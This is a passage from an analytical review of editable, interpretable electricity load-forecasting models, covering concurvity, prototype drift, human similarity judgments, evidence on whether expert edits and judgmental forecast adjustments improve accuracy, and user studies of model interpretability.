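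| Slope for today (GW per °C) | Slope for yesterday (GW per °C) | After several hot days (GW) | On the first hot day (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | +2.0 | +5.0 |

The models' predictions differ only on the first day of a heat wave, and the data contain almost no such days. Suppose an engineer finds the falling curve in the third model implausible and flattens it to zero. The predicted rise after several hot days then increases from 2 to 5 GW, which is wrong, because the curve was compensating for a slope of 1.0 that was too steep.

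Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It occurs when the values of one input's curve can be reproduced, exactly or approximately, by combining curves of other inputs. If h₁(x₁) = h₂(x₂) throughout the data, then for any number Δ

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + Δh₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δh₂(x₂)]

Two additive models can give the same forecasts with different curves. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) cites a 1989 result that the curves of a common type of additive model are unique if there is no concurvity, where one input's curve can be reproduced by combining curves of the other inputs. Load models are rarely completely free of concurvity, because temperature, sunshine, season and past load all move together.

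In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) demonstrate concurvity in NeuralProphet, a neural version of Prophet. They fitted a synthetic series using only a daily and a weekly cycle. With the simple default curves, the two cycles were distinct but the fit was poor. More flexible curves improved the fit, but the cycles acquired rapid wiggles that cancelled each other out. If an expert smoothed the wiggles out of the daily cycle, the opposite wiggles in the weekly cycle would remain and appear in the forecast.

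To reduce concurvity, the researchers penalize the average correlation between each pair of curves' contributions. They prove that concurvity is impossible if all these correlations are zero. In the NeuralProphet example, the penalty separated the cycles while keeping most of the improvement in fit. But it can't recover information that isn't in the data. When the researchers gave a model two identical inputs, the penalty made it rely on just one, without inherently favoring either. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the model was more likely to use the one that had generated the data.

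*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* gives an example in which the inputs aren't identical. The data came from known formulas, so the researchers knew which three inputs directly affected the outcome. A model using those three had a root mean squared error of 0.528 on test data. Replacing one of them with a related input that had no direct effect gave an error of 0.539, a difference within the variation between training runs. The paper suggests showing experts several good models instead of one. A load engineer could then see whether an odd stretch of the temperature curve appears in all of them or only in the model in use.

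GAM Changer, the editing tool by Wang and colleagues, shows how the cases affected by an edit differ from the rest of the data. When the researchers edited the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia for patients over 100, the tool showed that the edit disproportionately affected women. This helps an expert see who an edit will affect, but not decide how much of the risk to attribute to age and how much to sex.

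### A component's meaning can drift

After refitting, a prototype named "Spring Festival" may respond to different days. The expert named it based on when it was active, and nothing in training preserves that pattern if a different one fits better.

In *ICICLE*, Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) measured this drift in image classifiers trained on successive groups of bird species. They mapped which parts of a picture resembled each prototype, before and after further training, then divided the area that both maps covered by the area that either covered. With ordinary further training, this overlap averaged only 0.151. A prototype that had responded to a bird's wing could therefore come to respond to something different.

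The paper's own method, ICICLE, which penalises changes in a prototype's response to the parts of a picture that resemble it most, raised the overlap to 0.728. Drift may be less severe when an operator refits a load model, because the operator still has all the old data, whereas these classifiers had only data on the new species at each stage.

An operator can apply the same measure to days instead of pictures. Suppose the Spring Festival prototype had a weight above 0.5 on 27 days before the refit and on 30 days afterwards, with 19 days in both groups. Together the groups contain 38 different days, so the overlap is 19/38, or 0.5. The operator should look at the 11 new days before keeping the old name.

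Tying a prototype to a real case gives partial protection. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes an image model that, halfway through training, replaces each learned prototype with the most similar piece of a training image. That piece stays fixed while the rest of the model continues to learn. As with ProSeNet, this fixes the example but not which other cases the model treats as similar to it.

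Freezing the network and all the existing positions gives a stronger guarantee. In ProtoTS, the root weights depend only on these, so the refit leaves each root's weight on every past day unchanged. If the operator also freezes the other curves, the limit on the effect of a split still applies. But the new children can then use only the distinctions between days that the network has already learned.

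### The model's idea of similarity may not match a person's

A prototype whose meaning never drifts may still activate for reasons an expert wouldn't recognise. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested this with online workers, using six image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes and one other method that groups similar image parts. The workers judged first whether each prototype showed a relevant part of the subject, such as a bird or car, and then whether it resembled the part of a new picture that the model had matched to it.

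For TesNet, the best of the classifiers, workers found 95% of the prototypes interpretable but judged only 43% of the matches similar. For the other methods, they judged between 31% and 40% of the matches similar. A person can therefore understand a prototype and still be wrong about which new cases will activate it.

The model's similarity scores can also be fragile. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that ordinary JPEG compression could drastically lower the similarity score between image patches that still looked alike to a person. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, reproduces an example of the opposite error, in which a classifier gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that may look quite different from the bird being classified. The review considers the problem unresolved. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports matches that are 17% closer on average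 than those of the best earlier model, but it measures closeness with automatic scores that approximate human perception, not with human judgments.

These are all image classifiers, and a load forecaster may have a different kind of mismatch. ProtoTS measures similarity between a day's inputs and a prototype's position, without using the prototype's curve. An engineer who compares the curve with the load on a past day is therefore making a comparison that the model doesn't make. Two days with nearly identical load can have very different positions if their weather or calendar data differ.

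The formula limits how much a small change in a day's position can alter the weights. If the position moves by 0.1, no distance can change by more than 0.1, and a weight of 0.665 stays between 0.62 and 0.71. But the formula doesn't limit how far a small change in the inputs can move the position. An operator can test this by slightly altering the humidity or temperature for a past day and checking whether the weights stay about the same.

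There is less evidence on how people judge the similarity of time series. Eichmann and Zgraggen, in *Evaluating Subjective Accuracy in Time Series Pattern-Matching Using Human-Annotated Rankings*, note that researchers often test similarity measures by how well they classify or group labelled series, and often disregard whether people find the series similar. They instead compare the measures with rankings made by people. A utility could do the same by asking its engineers to rank past days by their resemblance to Spring Festival and comparing those rankings with the prototype weights.

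### Experts can disagree about the right edit

But the engineers might not agree with one another. According to *Ranking Time Series using a Time Warping Ideal Point Model*, experts who label time series often disagree, especially in medicine, where they apply subjective criteria and inconsistent thresholds. The paper recommends asking them to compare two series at a time, because relative judgments are usually easier and more consistent.

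Experts can also agree about what a curve means but disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as applicants' debts increased from 0% to 3% of their income. Five of the data scientists thought this made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing.

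Two of those five raised the score for people with little debt anyway. One wanted a consistent trend and expected other inputs to account for inexperience, while the other didn't want to penalise people for having no debt. A third participant kept the trend but smoothed out its small bumps. A fourth was uncomfortable with raising the score and would have consulted finance experts first.

GAM Changer would apply any of these edits exactly as requested. It also shows their effect on accuracy, records them and lets users undo them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards don't guarantee that users will avoid overfitting the model, introducing harmful bias or deliberately manipulating its predictions.

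## Do expert changes make forecasts more accurate?

Two published tests measured whether editing the components of a load-forecasting model improves its forecasts. The error fell by 9% for Spring Festival in ProtoTS and by 34% for one very hot day in an additive model. In both tests, the researchers who built the model also made the edits, and they didn't compare their edits with ones that required no expertise. There is far more evidence on people who adjust finished sales forecasts. Their changes improve accuracy for only slightly more than half of products.

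### The Spring Festival split

Peng and colleagues trained ProtoTS with five random seeds, which set the network's starting values. The average mean squared error on forecasts related to Spring Festival fell from 0.099 to 0.090 after they split the festival prototype. They don't report each seed's result or how widely the results varied.

Their other results give a rough idea of the chance variation. On the whole test set for the same region, the MSE had a standard deviation of 0.0074 across five seeds. Suppose the festival error varies by the same amount, and the researchers trained the edited models separately from the unedited ones. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard error of

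0.0074 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.0047

The improvement of 0.009 is 1.9 times this standard error, but with so few runs it would have to be about 2.3 times to be statistically significant by the usual threshold. The festival error probably also varies more than the error on the whole test set, because it averages over fewer days.

The evidence would be stronger if the researchers split the same five trained models, because they could then compare each model with itself. Both sets of invented results below match the reported averages.

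| Seed | Before the split | After, consistent effect | After, inconsistent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.094 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Average | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Luck in training would be a plausible explanation if two of the five runs got worse, but an unlikely one if all five improved by about 0.009.

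Even a consistent improvement would be weak evidence about future festivals. The data cover three years, so the test period probably contains only one Spring Festival, and all five runs forecast the same one. The load data are also synthetic, and Peng and colleagues don't describe how they were generated. Real households may behave differently during the festival than before it, but synthetic data contain this difference only if the generation method produced it.

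The split also gave the model a thirteenth leaf and another round of training, either of which might have lowered the error without any knowledge of Chinese holidays. To rule this out, the researchers could have trained the 12-leaf model for longer, split a random leaf, or used their automatic rule to choose which leaf to split. That rule might even have led to the same Spring Festival split, in which case the expert would have added nothing.

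#### The edit and the model's overall accuracy

ProtoTS's main results come from models without the expert edit. Averaged over four regions, ProtoTS had a mean squared error 48.3% lower than TiDE's and a mean absolute error 20.9% lower. TiDE was the best of the eight competing models. The table compares these gains with the effect of the edit in the region where the researchers made it.

| Comparison | Days scored | MSE without | MSE with | Reduction |
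|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert split | Spring Festival | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Tree of prototypes instead of a flat set | Whole test set | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| ProtoTS instead of TiDE | Whole test set | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.073 |

If festival days make up 6% of the test set, the edit lowers the region's overall error by about 0.0005, which is far too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. A grid operator may still value better forecasts for a few difficult days, but the festival days weren't especially difficult for this model. Before the edit, their error was 0.099, about 6% higher than the region's average of 0.093 on the whole test set over five seeds.

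Most of ProtoTS's advantage comes from parts that an expert can't read. Replacing the tree with a flat set of prototypes raised the average MAE over the four regions from 0.106 to 0.110, still well below TiDE's 0.134. Removing the bottleneck from the network raised the MAE to 0.143, worse than TiDE. A model with editable prototypes can therefore forecast well, but these results don't show that the prototypes, or anyone's edits to them, are the reason.

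### One very hot day in Henan

Yang and colleagues tested their interactive additive model on electricity load in Henan province on 14 July 2022, when the average surface temperature exceeded 40 °C. They divided each error by the actual load, squared the results, averaged them and took the square root, so an error of 0.0723 means a typical miss of about 7%.

| Model | Error on 14 July | Error on the whole test set |
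|---|---|---|
| Interactive model, unedited | 0.0723 | 0.0859 |
| After giving similar past days more weight | 0.0520 | Not reported |
| After also requiring load to rise from 0 to 25 °C | 0.0475 | Not reported |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, unedited | 0.0736 | 0.0878 |

The two edits reduced the error by 0.0248 in total. About four-fifths of this (0.0203) came from reweighting past days, in which the expert chose which days the model should imitate. The rest came from a rule about the shape of a curve.

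Yang and colleagues write that the edited model's error was about 54% of the boosting machine's. That figure matches 0.0475 divided by 0.0878, which is the edited model's error on 14 July divided by the boosting machine's error on the whole test set. When both errors are measured on 14 July, the ratio is 65%.

The improvement also came at unexpected times. The models had struggled most between noon and 16:00, when the heat was extreme, but the researchers report that reweighting significantly reduced the errors before 3:00 and after 20:00. They explain that the model had learned the load pattern of such days. Learning that pattern may be useful to a grid operator, but it differs from correctly extending the temperature curve into record heat. The rule for 0 to 25 °C is also unlikely to have directly improved forecasts on such a hot day. It may have helped mainly through the refit, which changes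 all the curves.

#### What happened on the other days

14 July is one of 25 days in the test set, which runs from 1 to 25 July. It was easier to forecast than the average test day, since the unedited model's error was 0.0723 that day and 0.0859 overall. The researchers don't report the edited model's error on the other 24 days, even though the reweighting gave ordinary past days almost no influence.

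A small increase in error on those days would cancel the gain. If every day has a full set of readings, the unedited model's error on the other 24 days was 0.0864. If the edits raised that to 0.0871, an increase of less than 1%, the error over the whole test set would be no lower than before. An operator could avoid this by using the edited model only on very hot days and the original on the rest, but would then need a rule for switching between them and would have to test that rule too.

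#### Whether the test day influenced the edits

The researchers chose past days that resembled 14 July. This is legitimate if they used only the weather to choose them, because an operator would have a weather forecast the day before. They added the rule after seeing that reweighting had distorted the cool end of the temperature curve, and they could also have seen this without knowing the load on 14 July.

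Doubling the weight of those days exactly 16 times is harder to justify, and the researchers don't explain the number. The paper doesn't say whether they tried several numbers and kept the one that worked best on 14 July. If they did, the reported error is too low. They could have ruled this out by choosing the number using an earlier hot day and then testing it once on 14 July.

### Corrected errors and new ones

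He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tested expert edits to a system that uses a language model to make yes-or-no decisions. The study offers only indirect evidence about load forecasting, but the system's editable part resembles an additive model. For a loan decision, the language model proposes factors such as stable employment and a good credit history. It then rates the likelihood of approval for many combinations of these factors, using words such as "likely" or "very unlikely". The system converts these words into probabilities and fits a logistic regression with a coefficient for each factor and each pair of factors. For a new applicant, the language model identifies which factors are present, and the regression calculates the probability of approval.

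Experts reviewed 100 decisions that the system had got wrong, 20 from each of five datasets. They set the coefficients of irrelevant factors to zero and added missing factors, which corrected 38 of the errors. A language model that reasoned step by step corrected only 12 when given equivalent written feedback.

Every decision in the sample was wrong and had only two possible answers, so any edit that changed the answer also corrected it. Random edits that changed 38 answers would have scored just as well. The paper doesn't report whether the experts knew that the answers were wrong, and therefore which answers were right.

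The researchers do not report checking whether the same edits also made correct decisions wrong, and that harm could easily outweigh the benefit. At its best average accuracy of 78.6%, the system would get 786 of 1,000 decisions right and 214 wrong. Correcting 38% of the errors would fix about 81 decisions. If the edits also made more than 10.3% of the correct decisions wrong, overall accuracy would fall.

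Another result in the paper may be a better guide to the net effect. Three credit analysts listed the factors they would use to judge loan applicants, without seeing the system's list. The researchers then added the factors the system had missed, such as the applicant's existing relationship with the bank. Accuracy on the credit data rose by 2.3%, or roughly 20 of the 1,000 applicants. The gain is modest, but it accounts for any new errors as well as the corrections.

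The comparison with written feedback mainly shows that edits are more reliable than instructions. Setting a factor's coefficients to zero completely removes its influence on the regression. When the researchers told language models in writing to ignore a factor, its influence fell by only 6% to 43%. The gap between 38 and 12 corrections may therefore reflect how fully each system applied the experts' advice rather than the quality of that advice. The sample also consisted of cases the edited system had gotten wrong, some of which the language model given written feedback may already have answered correctly.

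### When people adjust finished forecasts

Many companies forecast sales with a statistical program and let their planners change the results. Researchers can test whether these changes help by comparing the original and adjusted forecasts with actual sales. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones.

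An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Planners did not change most of the forecasts, so the evidence on adjustments comes from about 12,900 cases. The data come from three manufacturers that forecast monthly and a retailer that forecast weekly. The table shows the error as a percentage of actual sales, and the averages exclude the most extreme cases.

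| Planners' change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell but the average error rose. Many of these changes helped, but some overshot so badly that the added error outweighed the gains.

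Percentage errors exaggerate this problem because a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. However, planners also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward changes went the wrong way.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the difference to optimism, especially about sales promotions. They report that adjustments lowered the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that the gain would have exceeded 20 points if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. But the larger figure matches the average gain on just the forecasts that planners lowered, which was 20.3 points. The 3.6 points are an average over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts,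 and on that basis the gain without upward changes would have been about 9.3 points.

#### Reasons for a change

The size of an adjustment partly reflects how good the planner's reason was. Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners usually make large changes only when they have reliable information, because they risk an embarrassing mistake. Many small changes seemed to serve only to show that someone had reviewed the forecast. At the manufacturers, planners chose the right direction for 74% of the larger upward changes but only 55% of the smaller ones.

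People also find explanations for random movements in data. In one experiment that Fildes and colleagues describe, participants kept making unnecessary changes even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. An editing tool that shows experts the effect of each edit may therefore not be enough to prevent harmful edits.

Another explanation for the retailer's results is that its planners often raised forecasts deliberately, to set a stock level that demand would rarely exceed rather than to estimate the most likely sales. These changes score very badly when measured against actual sales. A load engineer could do the same by raising the forecast for the evening peak to guard against a blackout. It would be clearer to forecast the most likely load and then add a separate reserve.

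#### Newer studies

Adjustments also brought limited gains in the largest recent analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Raising forecasts was again more likely to make them worse, while lowering them usually helped, especially when the reduction was large. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the program lacked. A statistical correction for the planners' biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

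*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, but could make them worse when responding to pressure from other people or to poor incentives. The benefit with limited data supports the case for edits that cover rare holidays, though the summary doesn't include its size.

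Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of success. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where a program used forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. Letting staff override the forecasts raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The study also found that better forecasts don't necessarily lead to higher profits. Similarly, a smaller average error is of little use on a power grid if the remaining errors fall on the evening peak. An edit that slightly raises the average error could be worth making if it prevents a few costly shortages.

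#### Using judgment to train a model

A company can feed people's judgment into the model instead of letting them overwrite its forecast. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) tested Human-Guided Learning, which repeatedly weights human judgments and model predictions while training the model. It was more accurate than judgmental adjustment and three other established methods: correcting human judgments statistically, combining them with the model's forecasts, and using them as a model input.

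This suggests that the value of the same human knowledge can depend on how a model uses it. But learning how much to trust a planner requires a record of that planner's judgments. A company that sells hundreds of products can build this record quickly, but it accumulates slowly for an engineer who edits the Spring Festival curve once a year.

### What carries over to editing a model

The research on adjustments applies most directly to edits in which the expert decides how much to change. Component edits differ in this respect.

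| Change | What the expert decides | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a prototype | Which prototype to divide | The new curves and when each is active |
| Requiring a curve to rise | The input, range and direction | The amount |
| Redrawing a curve | The range, direction and amount | Nothing, unless the model is refitted |
| Adjusting a finished forecast | The case, direction and amount | Nothing |

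An engineer who is too optimistic about next year's demand could draw the evening peak too high, just as a planner might overestimate the effect of a promotion. In the ProtoTS split, the researchers didn't specify the direction or size of any change, so optimism about demand couldn't directly affect the new curves. They could still have been wrong that the festival had two patterns. Experts who see patterns in random sales figures may also see false patterns in three years of festival data.

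An edit lasts, so a badly drawn holiday curve affects every holiday until someone corrects it. But a lasting edit can be useful without being right every day.

To see why, let e be the actual load minus the forecast, and suppose an edit adds the same amount a to every affected forecast. The mean squared error changes by

a² − 2aē

where ē is the average of e over the affected days. If the forecasts are too low on average, the edit helps as long as a is positive and less than 2ē. Suppose forecasts of the evening peak were too low by 1, 3 and 5 GW at three festivals, so ē is 3 GW.

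| Edit | Remaining errors (GW) | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 5 | 11.7 |
| Raise by 4 GW | −3, −1, 1 | 3.7 |
| Raise by 7 GW | −6, −4, −2 | 18.7 |

Raising the curve by 4 GW makes the forecast for one festival worse but reduces the overall error by more than two-thirds. Raising it by 7 GW is in the right direction but increases the overall error. An expert who knows the usual size of an effect can therefore make a useful edit without predicting how each festival will differ. But if conditions change and the average effect ē falls below half the size of the edit a, the same edit will increase the error.

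Whether expert changes help also depends on the starting model. The programs in the 2006 study mostly extended past sales and did not account for coming promotions, so planners could clearly help by doing so. Some programs were also inaccurate. At the retailer, the program had a higher average error than a forecast that next week's sales would equal this week's. When planners lowered the program's forecasts, accuracy improved, but the average error was still 28.5%, compared with 24.5% for the simpler method.

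The load models in the editing tests already include weather forecasts and holiday dates, so to improve a forecast for a holiday, an engineer has to know something about that holiday that the model hasn't learned. The gains from adjusting sales forecasts may therefore overstate what editing could achieve in a good load model. They could also understate it, because load engineers know about physical relationships, such as the effect of heat on air conditioning, that may be more dependable than a sales team's expectations for a promotion.

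### An experiment to isolate expertise

A better test would compare an expert's edit with other edits of the same size to the same model. For prototype splits, researchers could create five versions of the same trained model.

| Version | Who or what chooses the leaf to split | What the comparison with the expert's version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training only | Nobody | Whether the benefit came from more training |
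| Random split | A random draw | Whether any additional leaf would have helped |
| Automatic split | The error-based rule | Whether the model could have managed without a person |
| Non-expert split | A data scientist with no experience of electricity load | Whether reading the charts was enough |
| Expert split | A load engineer | — |

Every split should add the same number of leaves, and all five versions should train for the same number of steps, with the same parts frozen and the same random seeds. The engineers shouldn't be the people who built the model, because skill with the software could then be mistaken for knowledge of electricity.

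A random split might fall on a leaf for summer working days and barely affect the forecast for Spring Festival. If the researchers then scored only the festival, the expert would do better simply by knowing which days counted. They could avoid this by drawing only from leaves that are active on the days they plan to score. They should also report the error for the whole year, to show whether an edit made ordinary days worse.

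For redrawn curves, edits could count as equal in size if they change the training forecasts by the same root mean squared amount. Suppose an engineer raises the holiday curve at 19:00. One comparison edit of equal size could raise the curve at a random time of day, and another could lower it at 19:00. If the engineer's edit made forecasts no more accurate than the random-time edit did, there would be no evidence that knowing when people use electricity had helped.

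The engineers would have to commit to their edits before seeing the results. For Spring Festival, they could submit each edit in December, along with the reason for it, the days it should affect and whether it should raise or lower the forecast load. The researchers would then freeze all the models and calculate the errors after the festival. The written predictions would also show whether an edit worked for the expected reason. For example, an engineer might predict a higher evening peak, but the edit might improve the forecasts at noon instead.

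The experiment would need many festivals, because an expert's advantage will vary from one to the next. Suppose that expert edits lower the error by an average of 9% more than automatic ones, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between festivals. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

7.84 × (20/9)² ≈ 39 festivals

where 7.84 is the standard factor for that combination of power and significance. A utility with one region would have to wait 39 years. Ten regions could provide 40 results in four years, but regions that share a holiday calendar and the same cold spell don't provide independent evidence, so the experiment would probably need more. Including other holidays would shorten the wait, as long as the engineers chose those holidays before seeing which forecasts had gone wrong.

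## Do editable components make a model easier to understand?

An edit that doesn't make forecasts more accurate may still be worthwhile if it helps people understand the model. Understanding can mean being able to read the model (seeing that a prototype describes holidays), predict its output (saying, before running it, that it will forecast about 58 GW for tomorrow evening) or spot its mistakes (realising that a forecast of 58 GW is too high). Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that nobody can measure interpretability directly, so researchers should measure what people can do with a model. In their experiments, the model that people could predict best did not help them spot its mistakes.

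### Reading a prototype forecaster

Peng and colleagues tested how well people can understand ProtoTS. They showed 24 users load forecasts for single days, each with an explanation of how the model had produced it. The users had to work out the season (summer, winter, or spring/autumn) and whether the day fell on a weekend, during Spring Festival or on a public holiday. They did the same for two other neural forecasters, TFT and N-BEATSx, with the three models in random order. TFT's explanations show how heavily the model weights each input time step, and N-BEATSx divides its forecast into parts such as trend and season.

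The users then rated each system on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". They marked their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. A favourable statement scores the rating minus 1, and an unfavourable one scores 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Answering every statement with a neutral 3 gives a score of 50.

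| Model | Correct answers about the inputs | Usability score |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTS | 77% | 73.4 |
| TFT | 64% | 29.7 |
| N-BEATSx | 62% | 38.7 |

Random guessing would give about 46% correct answers, but the 77% score is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how they chose the days. If they drew the days evenly from the whole year, someone who ignored the forecast and always answered "spring or autumn" and "no" would be right about 78% of the time. The difference between the models' scores is therefore better evidence than the 77%.

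Even that comparison favours ProtoTS, because its prototypes sort days into the same categories used in the questions. If users could see the prototypes' names, they could have answered some questions just by reading them. The task is also the reverse of an operator's work. An operator already knows whether tomorrow is a holiday and needs to know what the model will forecast and whether to trust that forecast.

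Peng and colleagues don't report the users' expertise or how they recruited them, so the study doesn't show how well load engineers would do. The users also didn't edit anything. The paper says the Spring Festival split improves explainability, but reports no test in which people read the model before and after the split.

### Editing prototypes to match people's judgments

ProSeNet, the classifier whose prototypes are real cases, does have a before-and-after test. In *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, Ming and Qu (2019) used a version that has 80 active prototypes and classifies short restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They showed online workers with no expertise in machine learning a review and three prototypes: the one the model rated most similar to the review and two random ones. The workers chose the prototype whose sentiment was most similar to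 the review's, or "none of the above".

The researchers treated the most popular answer to each question as correct and left out questions where most people chose "none of the above". The model chose the popular answer 61.8% of the time. Individual workers chose it 66.7% of the time, so people often disagreed with one another too.

The researchers then edited the model. For each question where its answer differed from the workers', they looked at the prototype it had selected and the reviews closest to that prototype. If those reviews expressed mixed sentiments, they deleted the prototype. If the reviews agreed but the prototype represented them poorly, they replaced it with one of the reviews. Using their own judgment, they replaced 13 prototypes and deleted five. After retraining, classification accuracy on test data was only 0.1% higher.

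In a second round with workers, the model's agreement with the popular choice rose 6.4 percentage points to 68.2%. The paper calls this a significant increase, but each round had only 70 questions, of which about 61 counted, so the rise amounts to about four questions. If the two rounds used independent samples of reviews, the difference has a standard error of about 8.6 points, which is larger than the rise itself. The workers' own agreement also rose, to 69.8%, so the second set of questions may have been slightly easier.

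Ming and Qu don't specify whether the second round used new reviews. If it reused the old ones, the score partly measures how well the edits fit the answers that prompted them. Still, the procedure would be useful for a load forecaster. Engineers could choose which prototype best matches a past day, and use any disagreements with the model to decide which prototypes to inspect.

### Predicting a model that you have edited

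*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing a model helps people predict its output. Its system, CoExplain, displays a neural network's decisions as a small decision tree. When a user rewrites the tree, the system converts it back into a network. On request, it can also use data to adjust the user's thresholds or rearrange the branches.

The 43 participants were from a university and studied a wide range of subjects. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it, and a third could edit it with CoExplain's help. Each person worked on three yes-or-no classification tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. For 20 cases per task, they predicted the AI's answer, first without seeing the tree and then with it. The table shows how often their predictions were correct.

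| Task | Tree visible? | Read only | Edited alone | Edited with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income | Yes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | No | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices | Yes | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | No | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease | Yes | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The researchers attribute the editors' advantage partly to the generation effect, in which people learn material better when they produce it themselves. However, the groups were predicting the outputs of different models, and many editors had largely written theirs. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

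The editors' task was also easier because their trees were closer to the guideline, a small decision tree that everyone received as background knowledge. The researchers deliberately trained the AI on data with a different pattern from the guideline. The read-only group's tree differed from the guideline by 13.7 changes on average, compared with 3.1 for people who edited alone. Someone who had edited nothing could probably have predicted many of the edited models just by remembering the guideline.

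A fairer test would have a second person read each edited tree without changing it. If the editor predicted the tree's output better than the reader did, editing itself would have helped. For a power grid, the reader's accuracy matters as much as the editor's, because the engineer on duty may not be the person who edited the model.

Editing also changed the model's accuracy. On the kind of data the AI was originally trained for, accuracy was 78.9% in the read-only group, 59.8% after people edited alone and 69.9% after they edited with help. On data matching the guideline, it was 49.5% in the read-only group, 71.4% after people edited alone and 75.7% after they edited with help. The edits therefore improved the model only if the guideline described the cases it would face. Similarly, an engineer could predict a load model's output perfectly because the way it treats holidays matches the engineer's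 own mistaken belief about them.

### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people correct it. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that added up contributions from features such as floor area. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

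People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. Yet for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing how it worked. They would have done better to follow the predictions more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

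In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms essentially removed it. The researchers suggest that the details of the formula had distracted people from those of the apartment. They recommend warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and possibly hiding the formula until they request it. An operator could follow this advice by writing down an expected evening peak before opening the chart of prototype weights.

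#### Newer experiments

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to load forecasting. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from an additive model, and showed about half of them its six curves, including those for temperature and time of day. Seeing the curves did not significantly increase people's use of the model, and it reduced their errors only slightly. People were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its finished forecasts, but nobody could change the curves.

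Seeing a model's parts can also make people trust it too readily. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details. The separate assessments raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%.

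The change came from cars on which the two assessments agreed. For these, people rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. But agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. Both assessments also came from the same language model, so they could share its mistakes. An engineer who sees the temperature curve and the past-load curve both raising a forecast could make a similar error, since both curves come from the same training data.

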